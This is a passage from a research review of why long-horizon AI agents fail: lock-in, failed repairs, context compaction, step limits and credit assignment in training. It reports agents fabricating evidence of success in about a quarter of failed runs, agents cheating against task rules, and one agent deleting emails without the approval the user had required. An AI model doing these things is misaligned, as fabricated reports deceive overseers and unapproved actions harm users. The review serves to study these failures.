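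Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, found a similarly small difference among agents that operate desktop applications. They restored failed runs to a point after the error that caused the failure and let the agent continue without warning it. The agents completed the task in 15.6 percent of runs where they recognized the problem and 12.2 percent where they didn't. Agents that recognized the problem often left the damaged data as it was or repaired only some of the consequences.

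Zhao and colleagues report a much larger gap. Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74 and 72 percent). But agents responded to at least one signal in 92 percent of successful runs, while only 37 percent of failed runs had a response before lock-in. The comparison is uneven because successful runs have no lock-in, so their agents have the whole run to respond. The median lock-in also comes four steps before the median first sign of failure, so many of the agents that didn't respond before lock-in probably hadn't received a signal yet.

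Outside warnings can change an agent's behaviour quickly, at least for a while. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a monitor that watches coding agents and sends them corrective instructions. In runs with a single intervention, 91 percent of agents stopped the misbehaviour. The rate was 94 percent for loops, 92 percent for failed tool calls and 88 percent for departures from the user's instructions. But a language model judged recovery from the next 15 steps, checking only that the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making progress, so an agent counted as recovered could still fail the task. Some agents would presumably have stopped without help.

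### Short repairs and long ones

Zhao and colleagues found that successful repairs took a median of 5 steps and failed ones a median of 12. They recommend limiting how long agents spend on a repair, because continuing past the usual length of a successful one rarely helps.

The medians support part of this advice. If an agent had the same chance of fixing the problem at every step, and the same chance of giving up, successful and failed repairs would last equally long. The difference suggests that the odds get worse as a repair goes on, perhaps because agents fix the easy errors quickly, leaving the hard ones. But half of the successful repairs took five steps or more, so an agent that always stopped at five would abandon many repairs that would have succeeded. Setting a sensible limit requires knowing what share of the repairs still under way after five or ten steps eventually succeed, which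 the medians don't show.

The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. There was no gap in 39 percent of failed runs, while in 44 percent it lasted at least three steps. Lock-in means only that no recovery came later, so it comes almost at once when the agent never reconsiders its mistake. The one-step median therefore doesn't mean that an agent had only one step to finish a repair.

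### What agents do after lock-in

Only 18 percent of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues sorted all the failed runs by what the agent mostly did in its remaining steps.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps after lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
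| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Repairing the wrong problem is the most damaging behaviour. The agent detects that something is wrong but misidentifies the cause, then makes one reasonable repair after another that doesn't address the real cause. This behaviour and repeating a failed approach together account for 39 percent of failed runs but 68 percent of the steps after lock-in.

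Failed recovery therefore has a large effect on late steps. By the earlier estimates, agents took about 35,600 steps after a decisive error, more than half of all the steps in the data set. An error rate calculated across all runs at step 40 would probably describe mostly agents that had already failed.

Training could change the rate of late errors without making agents any better at late work. An agent that learned to stop when it was stuck would take many fewer wrong steps late in its runs, and one that learned to keep trying would take more, even if the chance of a fatal error at each step stayed the same.

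Some serious late errors are also consequences of early ones. Agents fabricated success in 26 percent of failed runs, for example by claiming results they didn't have. In 84 percent of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in. Preventing the early error would presumably prevent much of this fabrication, even though a tally of error types by position would show it as a late problem.

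### Training agents to recover

Reinforcement learning can improve recovery even when it rewards only the final result. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after such training. The researchers inserted a wrong action into a run and had both versions continue from the resulting state. They did this in FrozenLake, a game where the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in a programming task where the agent can revise its code over several turns.

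The trained version chose the better next action in 65.7 percent of these error states in FrozenLake and 67.3 percent in programming. Success from these states also rose, from 38.6 to 51.3 percent in FrozenLake and from 22.9 to 38.5 percent in programming, so about a fifth fewer attempts failed in each case. But in ordinary states, it chose the better action less than half the time. In the formula's terms, training seems to have raised r without lowering e.

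This is good evidence that training can improve an agent's response to a fresh error. The researchers inserted the error just one step earlier, so it had little time to cause further damage. The completion rates are weaker evidence of repair skill than the agent's next action, because an agent can also finish more tasks by avoiding new errors.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on errors that had had time to spread. For the training examples, they took failed runs, gave a model a hint about what had gone wrong, and let it continue. They kept the continuations that completed the task and removed the hints, so that the trained model had to find the error by itself. They then tested it on failures by the original model, at different numbers of steps after the error.

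| Steps since the error | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices a problem, before training | 25.8% | 21.4% | 23.9% | 18.5% | 14.3% | 15.6% |
| Notices a problem, after training | 41.5% | 37.0% | 38.6% | 34.2% | 30.8% | 29.0% |
| Completes the task, before training | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Completes the task, after training | 4.7% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |

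The completion rates count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so they are higher than single-attempt rates would be. Training increased how often the model noticed the error by 13 to 17 percentage points at every delay. The gain in completed tasks was small even right after the error and fell to zero at a delay of 20 steps. The trained model still earned more partial credit at every delay, so it must have repaired some of the damage or completed other parts of the task.

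Recovery may still be possible after 20 steps, despite the zeros. The test included only 273 states at that delay, spread over the failures of six agents, so a success rate of 1 percent could have produced no successes. Recovery also didn't get steadily harder for every agent. GPT-5.5 completed 20.1 percent of its tasks when it resumed right after the error, 25.5 percent after 20 steps and 18.9 percent after 25. The set of failures also differs between delays, since only runs that continued long enough could supply a state 25 steps after the error.

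The delays in the table also don't show how recovery depends on where in the run the error occurs. A late error at step 80 has little time to spread if the agent addresses it at step 82, while an error at step 2 can do damage for 25 steps before the agent has finished a third of the work. The results suggest that training helps most when the agent gets a chance to repair an error soon after it occurs.

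Hu and colleagues also ran a control to check whether the gain came only from more practice with the same applications. They trained the original model on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. This control model noticed 23.6 percent of errors on average, up from 19.9 percent before training, while the model trained on recoveries noticed 35.2 percent. When the agents started tasks from the beginning, recovery training raised the share of tasks solved from 9.2 to 24.5 percent, and the control training raised it to 13.8 percent. These solve rates don't show whether the model trained on recoveries made fewer errors or repaired more of them.

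Other methods also train agents to recover from errors. *ReTerm* (2026) restores the states in which a terminal agent failed and has a stronger model demonstrate how to continue. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to simulated robots that start from saved error states. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) turns failed tool calls into new training exercises, because ordinary reinforcement learning only lowers the score for an error and learns nothing from tasks where every attempt fails. *PALADIN* (2025) gives extra weight in training to the steps that correct a tool failure.

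Much of this work on tools concerns errors that the agent can see. A failed call typically returns a message, but a false assumption, the most common decisive error in Zhao and colleagues' terminal runs, may not produce one for a long time. Better handling of failed calls might not help an agent discover that it misunderstood the task at step 3.

Tests can also cover only one part of the run. *Bench2Robust* (2026) describes an earlier test of recovery from tool failures that always placed the failure at the agent's first call. An agent could do well on such a test and still recover poorly 100 steps into a task, when it has more work to protect and more places to look for the cause.

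Training with more errors isn't always better, either. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which tools randomly returned a message that they were unavailable. Failure rates of up to 5 percent during training had little effect on the final success of a small model with 3 billion parameters. At 10 percent, the model learned more slowly and completed noticeably fewer tasks.

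### Where the remaining failures fall

Nobody appears to have measured whether the failures that remain after an agent is trained to recover from errors happen mainly during repairs. Such a measurement would be easy to misread, because training can raise the share of failures that happen during repairs without making the agent worse at repairing errors.

Suppose an agent notices 40 percent of its serious errors and repairs half of those it notices. Out of 100 errors, it misses 60, tries and fails to repair 20, and repairs 20. Failed repairs account for a quarter of its 80 failures. Now suppose training teaches it to notice 80 percent of its errors, but it still repairs only half of those. It misses 20, tries and fails to repair 40, and repairs 40. Failed repairs now account for two thirds of its 60 failures, although each repair is as likely to succeed as before.

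A fair comparison would measure the fraction of attempted repairs that fail, before and after training. It would also have to compare errors of similar difficulty, because an agent that notices more errors may attempt harder repairs.

There is some indirect evidence that repair takes up more of a trained agent's run. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) studied a coding agent whose underlying model had received extra training in filling in missing code. With this training, the agent made 7.4 edits per solved task instead of 3.3, and its runs grew from 15.1 to 23.6 steps. Error messages appeared in roughly nine runs out of ten with or without the training. We would expect this pattern from an agent that persists with repairs, but the agent could also have made more edits because it was now solving harder tasks.

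In Nanda and colleagues' data from Meta, agents using Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions less often than those using Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2 percent of runs compared with 18.7 percent), but got stuck in loops more often (3.6 percent compared with 2.2 percent). Their definition of a loop includes repeated failed attempts by an agent to fix errors it had introduced, so this is another hint that training moved failures into repairs. But the comparison can't show that, because the two models differ in more than training and engineers may have given them different kinds of work. Loops were still much rarer than failures to follow instructions.

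## Running out of context, steps or time

Repairs take steps, and an agent usually has a limited number. A benchmark may cap the steps, time or money an agent can spend on a task, and the context window limits how much of its own history the model can read. "The agent ran out of context" can therefore describe three different problems, and each should look different in a plot of hazard by step.

| Problem | What happens | Expected hazard |
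|---|---|---|
| The context fills up | The model has to work from a longer text at every step | Rises gradually |
| Information disappears | The harness cuts or summarises old text, so the model can no longer read it | Jumps at each summary |
| The run hits a limit | The harness stops the agent before it has finished | Spikes at the limit |

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes the context window's fixed limit from context rot, the loss of accuracy as the text gets longer. Because of context rot, harnesses often compact the history (replace it with a shorter version) well before the window is full. The model then no longer has access to anything the shorter version leaves out.

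Real plots would be messier than the table. Some commands print much more text than others, so runs would need their first summary at different steps, and the jumps would blur together and look like a gradual rise. To see the jumps, you would have to count steps from each summary instead of from the start of the run. A summary also shortens the context, which should lower the hazard from context rot at the same time as the hazard from lost information goes up. The spike at the limit appears only in a plot of when runs end, because an agent that the harness stops at step 60 may have made its first error at step 5.

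### When the context fills up

In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) studied how input length affects a model's performance. They expect a larger effect in real applications, which are more complex than their tests. According to *Slipstream* (2026), earlier work reported that accuracy dropped by 13.9 to 85 percent even when the text still contained all the relevant information. Such a decline could make a first error more likely late in a run, as length alone did for the smaller models in the running-sum experiment.

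Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, looked for a link between full memory and breakdowns in much longer runs. Their agents managed a simulated vending machine, emailing suppliers, restocking, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Most models had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and look them up later.

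Every model had runs that went badly wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, stopped selling after 102 days on average, 51 days after its memory filled up. Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped 2 days after its memory filled up, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson concluded that the breakdowns were not directly related to full memory.

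That correlation is weak evidence because it depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111. Its mean and minimum scores are identical, so it may have had only one run. The correlation across the other eight models is 0.81. The 0.81 correlation doesn't show that full memory causes breakdowns either, since an agent that gets stuck without advancing the simulated date would stop selling and fill its memory on an early day.

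Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke down 51 days after its context reached its fixed size. If a growing context were the only problem, performance should have stopped getting worse once the context stopped growing. The delay doesn't rule out lost information, though, because from the day the context filled, each new message pushed an old one out of view.

The transcripts instead suggest that agents made a false assumption and then failed to recover from it, which can happen without a shortage of memory. Typically, an agent assumed that an order had arrived because the expected delivery date had come. It tried to stock the machine, got an error and treated this as a crisis, when it only had to wait. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as theft.

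Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of memory, and it did worse with more memory. They ran each setting five times and results varied widely between runs, so this is only weak evidence that context rot mattered.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's money after a simulated year, so it doesn't show when the agent went wrong.

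### What summaries leave out

If every summary damaged the agent's work, scores should fall as summaries accumulate. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making a harness summarise at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The agents had to reproduce research papers, rebuild programs from scratch or train small language models. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models summarised their work 15 to 28 times per run on average. At the highest, they and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged two summaries or fewer.

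The setting made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more summaries. But when reproducing papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above, and its scores began to fall after about eight summaries. The study covers only a few tasks, with two runs for each combination of task and setting, so it could easily miss a small effect.

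Salle and colleagues think these benchmarks are forgiving because the agent's work is on disk, so the agent can open its files after a summary and see what it has done. The quality of the summary can still matter. When a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed about the same.

Rules about how to work are harder to recover, since they may appear only in the user's first message. In the tasks that involved rebuilding programs, the instructions contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist.

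The first summary removed 31 percent of the rules, and each of the next nine removed only about 7 percent of the rules that remained. If every summary had removed 31 percent, almost no rules would have been left after the tenth. But these averages combine models that lost rules at very different rates. A typical summary by Claude Opus 4.6 was missing 0.51 rules, and one by GPT-5.3-Codex was missing 2.73.

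Summaries also drop instructions in ordinary use. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary dropped 6 percent of users' requirements for what to build, but 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of instructions about what to leave alone. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports much heavier losses, with at most 28.6 percent of such side constraints surviving in its natural coding cases. It also describes an agent that deleted ten emails without asking after a summary dropped the user's request to approve deletions.

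Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the evaluator checks. The agent that deleted the emails did the task as the summary described it, so it might pass a test of the final inbox. Broken instructions could then rise sharply at the summary without any jump in failed tests. But a lost rule doesn't explain every violation. In the program-rebuilding runs where agents cheated, they started before the first summary.

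Summaries can also use up the step budget. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) points out that an aggressive summary compresses what the agent has just learned, so the agent uses time and tokens finding it again. In *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), one method of shortening the context raised the number of model calls on terminal tasks by about 180 percent for a Qwen model and 152 percent for Devstral. The agents solved these tasks both with and without the method, so failed runs don't explain the extra calls. Under a tight limit on calls, some of those successes would have become failures.

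*Beyond Compaction* (2026), which proposes an alternative to summaries, argues that summaries introduce new errors when the agent has the least budget left to correct them. An agent that summarizes late in a task does have few steps and little time left, but the summary frees up context.

### Agents that learn to summarise

Training can include the summaries. *MEM1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach an agent to merge what it needs into a short memory at every turn and discard the rest. According to Salle and colleagues, the programming-tool company Cursor trains its Composer model on runs that include the model's own summaries.

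An outcome reward scores each summary by whether the run succeeded, regardless of the summary's quality. *RECAP* (2026) therefore adds a separate signal for each summary's effect. Its harness also keeps the task instruction and the last few steps word for word, which would prevent rules such as those against cheating from being lost in a summary.

No published study seems to compare where in a task agents fail before and after this kind of training. Such a comparison would have to measure the hazard in the steps just before and just after each summary, for the agent with and without the training. GPT-5.4 tolerates repeated summaries, which is consistent with a benefit from training, but Salle and colleagues can't tell whether newer models write better summaries or have had more practice continuing from them.

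### A limit of sixty steps

An agent can also fail at the limit without any loss of context or any error it couldn't repair. Suppose a task needs 40 steps, the harness stops the agent after 60, and each repaired error costs 5 extra steps. The agent can afford four repairs. If it makes an error with probability e at each of the 40 necessary steps, and always repairs it, the chance that it runs out of steps is

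P(five or more errors) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(40, k) eᵏ(1 − e)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to place k errors among 40 steps. The table gives the result for three limits.

| Limit | Repairs that fit | Runs over the limit, 5% error rate | Runs over the limit, 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 2 | 32% | 78% |
| 60 steps | 4 | 5% | 37% |
| 80 steps | 8 | under 0.1% | 1.5% |

At a limit of 60 steps, halving the error rate cuts these failures almost eightfold. Raising the limit to 80 nearly eliminates them without changing the agent.

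Two hypothetical agents each have a 10 percent error rate per step and a limit of 60 steps. One gives up at its first error, so it completes only 1.5 percent of runs, and its median failure is at step 7. The other repairs every error and completes 63 percent of runs, and all its failures come at step 60. If training turned the first agent into the second, failures would move from the start of the run to the end, even though the error rate at each step stayed the same.

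The remaining failures would confuse an annotator looking for one decisive error. In 44 percent of them, the agent makes exactly five errors and repairs them all, but avoiding any one of them would have saved the run.

### How many failures end at a limit

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which an agent analyses a compiled program to find a hidden string. About seven in ten of the 852 failed runs were cut off. The agent had spent its budget in 50 percent of failed runs and reached a cap on rounds of planning in 19 percent, while another 2 percent timed out or were killed. The agent gave up in a further 25 percent.

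How failed runs ended depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet exhausted its budget in 95 percent of its failures, while the Codex model gave up in 98 percent of its failures. The difference may be mostly in how long the models persist, so these percentages don't establish that Claude Sonnet fails later in a task than the Codex model.

Few of these runs succeeded with higher limits. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 turned about 4 of 28 failures by Claude Opus 4.7 and 3 of 29 by GPT-5 into successes. Telling Codex to keep going fixed 10 to 15 percent of the failures in which it had given up. Most of the other runs used up the larger allowance or hit the next limit, and Codex reached the cap on rounds instead of giving up, much like the agent in the example.

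The true benefit may be even smaller, because Benkraouda and colleagues made only one attempt per setting. Some runs that succeeded only under the new limits might also have succeeded on a second try under the old ones. They conclude that the agents failed because they lacked competence, not resources. This fits the results on the harder challenges, where 76 percent of successful runs identified the program's main algorithm, compared with 46 percent of failed ones.

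Other agents reach their limits because the task is long. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) distinguishes the two cases in an agent that works with parts of the screen hidden for security. Some runs used up their turns because the agent couldn't identify the right button. Others met few such obstacles but ran out of steps on tasks like collecting several invoices from emails and forwarding them. A higher limit would probably help the second group much more than the first.

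The share of failures caused by running out of steps also falls as models get stronger, at least in *WorldBench* (2026). The step limit accounted for up to 43 percent of failures by the weakest models, while the strongest models' failures were mostly runs that finished with a wrong result. The comparison can't isolate the effect of training because these are different models, but the arithmetic gives the same pattern when the error rate drops and the limit stays the same.

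A run that ends at the limit has often gone wrong much earlier. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarted 47 failed software-repair runs from various points to see how often the agent could still succeed. Eighteen of those runs had originally reached the step limit. Across all 47, the median decisive step came 28 percent of the way through, and no run was lost only at the last step. However, the study chose tasks that the agent solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, which excludes tasks that are almost impossible within the limit.

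Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, so they are more likely to reach any limit. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), they were 12.6 to 82.5 percent longer, depending on the agent and benchmark. But length may not be the cause of failure. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção in which the link between length and failure reversed after controlling for task difficulty. On tasks of equal difficulty, a limit may therefore cut off runs that were more likely than average to succeed.

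### How training treats unfinished runs

Runs are also stopped at a limit during reinforcement learning, and developers have to decide how to score the runs that reach it. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. Three attempts succeed, three end with a wrong answer and two reach the limit. A common type of algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average of all eight.

If an unfinished run scores 0, like a wrong answer, the average is 0.375 and both fall 0.375 below it. The agent learns to avoid what it did in the unfinished runs, including the good steps. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, describes this penalty as noise because it marks sound reasoning as wrong when the limit cuts it short.

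*Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) penalises such runs more heavily, with a score of −1 for reaching the turn limit without an answer. In the example, the average would drop to 0.125. A wrong answer would score 0.125 below that average and an unfinished run 1.125 below, nine times as far. Training this way strongly favours submitting an answer before the limit, even a wrong one. The agent's failures could therefore move from the limit to earlier steps without its work improving.

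The opposite choice is to leave unfinished runs out of the update. *Video-o3* (2026), which trains a model to search long videos, zeroes the learning signal from any run that doesn't finish within the limits, so that the agent isn't punished for taking many turns. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does much the same because overlong runs made its training unstable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a milder option for limiting the length of a model's answers: a penalty that starts at a safe length and grows steadily up to the maximum length.

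Leaving these runs out avoids penalizing good work that needed more time, but an agent stuck in a loop also gets no direct correction. If training then reduces only wrong answers, unfinished runs become a larger share of the remaining failures.

The choice can also determine whether training works. An earlier project, DeepSWE, found that leaving out unfinished runs made training more stable. When *SWE-Master* (2026) tried this with another programming agent, rewards declined steadily until training collapsed. Its own scoring method kept training stable, and the agent's runs grew longer. *SWE-Master* attributes the difference from DeepSWE's result to harder training data and to starting with a model that had already learned from long demonstrations. It didn't test these explanations separately or compare where in a run the agent's errors occurred under the two methods.

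## Which steps the training signal reaches

An agent learns from the states in its training data and their scores. Both cover some steps of a long run more than others, so training may not lower the error rate by the same proportion at every step.

### What imitation leaves out

A model trained by imitation sees few examples of how to recover from a mistake, because the expert it copies rarely makes one. This mismatch between the states it sees in training and the states it reaches in use is called covariate shift.

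Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much the mismatch can cost. Suppose the student disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits, and each bad step costs at most 1. Over a run of T steps, the student's extra cost is at most

T²ε

The two factors of T arise because the student has T chances to leave the expert's path and, in the worst case, never returns to it, so a single departure spoils up to T steps. With ε at 0.1 percent, a student that never recovers averages 1.3 bad steps in a 50-step run and 4.9 in a 100-step run, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of bad steps.

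The T² factor applies to the number of bad steps rather than the number of failed runs. A run can fail only once, so if runs are scored only as success or failure, imitation adds at most Tε to the failure rate, however badly the student behaves after it first departs from the expert. In its account of the conventional analysis, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also links the T² factor to tasks with a reward at every step.

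The result therefore concerns recovery more than first errors, because the student is in the states its training covered best until it departs from the expert's path. But a student can drift from the expert's habits without making an error, for instance by reading different files, and these small differences add up over a long run.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured this drift in software repair. They converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers and measured the distance between two student models and the expert they had learned from, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Random subsets of the expert's runs stayed close together, so the length of the text doesn't explain the rise. But the measure counts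 harmless differences as well as errors, so it isn't an error rate.

### Training on the student's own states

The remedy is to train the student on the states it reaches itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduces a method for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student first learns from the expert's runs. It then attempts the task, and the expert records what it would have done in each state the student reached. The student trains again on all the examples so far, and the cycle repeats.

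With DAgger, the extra loss is at most about uTε, where ε is now the student's error rate in the states it visits during training. The factor u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If the wrong action deletes the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even one that can ask the expert for advice.

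*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to small software agents. At each turn, either the student or its teacher was picked at random to act, and the teacher's share of turns shrank as training went on. The student learned from the teacher's choice at every turn, whichever of them had acted. A student with 4 billion parameters solved 11.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, before training, 22.9 percent after ordinary imitation, and 27.3 percent after DAgger.

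Context overflow fell from about 14 percent of all runs before training to about 1 percent after DAgger. Its share of the runs that ended without a submitted fix rose from 29 percent to 58 percent, but those runs fell from 48 percent of all runs to 2 percent. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that long context is the main remaining bottleneck.

Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler procedure, in which the student starts a run, the expert takes over at a random turn, and the student trains on the expert's part of the runs that pass the tests. Their larger student solved 31.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified before this training. It solved 39.0 percent after training on 961 of these runs and 961 ordinary expert runs, compared with 36.0 percent after training on 3,000 ordinary expert runs.

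Lauffer and colleagues also compared early and late takeovers, and write that later switching helps more. Students solved 31.0 percent of the tasks if the expert had taken over in turns 0–6, 32.4 percent for turns 7–15, and 32.6 percent for turns 16–30. But the difference between the earliest and latest groups is eight tasks out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

### One score for every step

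Reinforcement learning uses the agent's own runs, so it includes the states that imitation leaves out. Its weakness is that an outcome reward doesn't show which steps were good. GRPO, a common method, compares each of n attempts at a task with their average. From the rewards r, it computes an advantage for each run i:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n

Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores. The algorithm then applies the same advantage to every step of the run. *InT* (2026) points out that this can reinforce steps that contributed nothing to a success and suppress correct steps that came before a mistake.

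Lauffer and colleagues found that useless steps in successful runs can do harm. In some of their training runs, the agent got stuck in a loop but still passed the tests. When the researchers left these runs in the data, the larger student's score fell from 40.0 to 36.4 percent. The student learned by imitation, but its training gave every step of the expert's part equal credit, just as an outcome reward does.

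*My FAULT* (2026) notes that if every run in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. This often happens when a weak agent attempts long tasks. The untrained agent in the earlier 50-step example, with its 10 percent hazard, succeeds in only 0.5 percent of runs, so a group of eight runs contains a success about 4 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such groups, about 960 provide no signal, and only about 118 of the 8,000 runs reach step 41 without an error.

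In a group of eight runs with one success, the successful run has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed run has −0.125. Most of the failed runs went wrong in the first ten steps, so nearly all of the agent's actions in steps 41–50 of those runs came after the error that caused the failure. The algorithm penalises these later actions whether or not they were sound.

If all eight runs contain the same sound step, its credit from the one successful run cancels its penalties from the seven failed runs (0.875 − 7 × 0.125 = 0). But a sound step that occurs only in failed runs is only penalized, so an agent that correctly diagnoses its error too late to fix it will learn to avoid the diagnosis. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore restores some credit to steps in failed runs that closely resemble steps in successful ones. This wouldn't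 help with the late diagnosis unless a successful run contained a similar step.

### Whether early steps improve first

On a single task, training need not improve the early steps first, even though few runs reach the late steps without an error. Every run includes step 1, but getting it right raises the chance of success only from zero to 0.57 percent, because any of the 49 remaining steps could still go wrong. Only 1.48 percent of runs reach step 41 without an error, but getting that step right raises the chance of success from zero to 39 percent. Multiplying the share of runs that reach each step without an error by the increase in the chance of success gives 0.57 percent for both steps.

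The same holds for any pattern of hazards. Suppose training could adjust each step separately, and write θₜ for the log-odds of getting step t right. Then

∂P(success)/∂θₜ = P(success) × hₜ

On average, then, an outcome reward gives the strongest training signal to the steps with the highest hazard, wherever they occur in the run. If all steps have the same hazard, they receive equally strong signals.

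The prediction that early steps improve first is stronger when the training tasks differ in length. A group of eight attempts can teach the agent something only if it contains both successes and failures, and the table shows how often this happens.

| Task length | Hazard per step | Runs that succeed | Groups with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10% | 35% | 97% |
| 50 steps | 10% | 0.5% | 4% |
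| 50 steps | 1% | 60.5% | 98% |
| 50 steps | 0.1% | 95% | 33% |

An untrained agent learns from nearly every group on the short tasks and almost none on the long ones. Skills that both kinds of task require, such as finding the right file, improve from the start. The short tasks end before step 41, so skills that an agent needs only late in a long task improve little until it can learn from more of the long-task groups.

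Late steps may also be harder to learn because they vary more. All runs of a task begin in the same state, but by step 41 they may all be in different states. The 1,000 groups in the example contain about 41 successful runs, a small sample of the situations an agent can face that late. *The Horizon Gap* describes outcome rewards as sparser and noisier per step in longer runs. However, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to steps, warns that no universal rule links the noise to length alone.

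With more training, the agent could become as reliable on late steps as on early ones. As it improves, more of its runs reach the late steps, and the equation implies that steps with a higher hazard get a stronger training signal. If the hazard has fallen to 0.1 percent in the first ten steps but is still 10 percent afterwards, the signal is 100 times as strong on a late step as on an early one.

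But this assumes that the training tasks are long enough to include those steps, and that late errors are as easy to correct as early ones. The signal also weakens once the agent rarely fails. At a hazard of 0.1 percent, two thirds of groups contain only successes, so they provide no signal for correcting the remaining errors. Developers may stop training before late steps become as reliable as early ones, or further training on the same tasks may come to have little effect.

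One experiment gives some reason to doubt that early steps always benefit first from training. Zhu and colleagues tested a model before and after reinforcement learning, varying the number of turns it could take. The trained model's advantage grew with the number of turns. With few turns, the untrained model did better on some tasks, even where both had plenty of room to improve. If training had mainly improved the first few actions, we would expect some benefit with few turns too. But each model had eight attempts per task, which can hide an improvement in its success rate on a single attempt.

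### Rewards for individual steps

A reward for each step could separate a sound action from the lost run around it. One method, GiGPO, finds moments when several runs of the same task faced the same observation, and compares what happened next. As *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the advantage of a step is

Aₜ = (gₜ − μ) / σ

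where gₜ is the reward that followed the step, with later rewards counting for less, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for all the steps with that observation. If three runs show the same web page and only the run that clicked a certain filter goes on to succeed, that click gets the credit.

Such comparisons are probably easiest early on, before the runs diverge. They can also mislead, since two runs can show the same observation even when one has a damaged file that the observation doesn't reveal. And if every run in the group fails, there is still no difference in outcome to compare.

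The reward that follows a step also depends on everything the agent does afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the credit for a step when later events account for most of the variation in the reward, and reports consistent improvements on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. More events follow an early step, so this adjustment would presumably give late steps a larger share of the credit.

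Another approach grades each step against a rubric. *TRCA* (2026) relies mainly on these grades when a group contains no success, so the 960 wasted groups in the example would become somewhat useful. But grading could favour early steps. Few runs reach the late steps without an error. An outcome reward compensates for this because each late step in those runs matters more to the result, whereas a grade counts the same at every step. In the example, the agent would get 8,000 grades for step 1 but only 118 for step 41 in runs with no earlier error. Grading good steps in runs that have already gone wrong would reduce the imbalance, but it wouldn't teach the agent how to finish a task that is going well.

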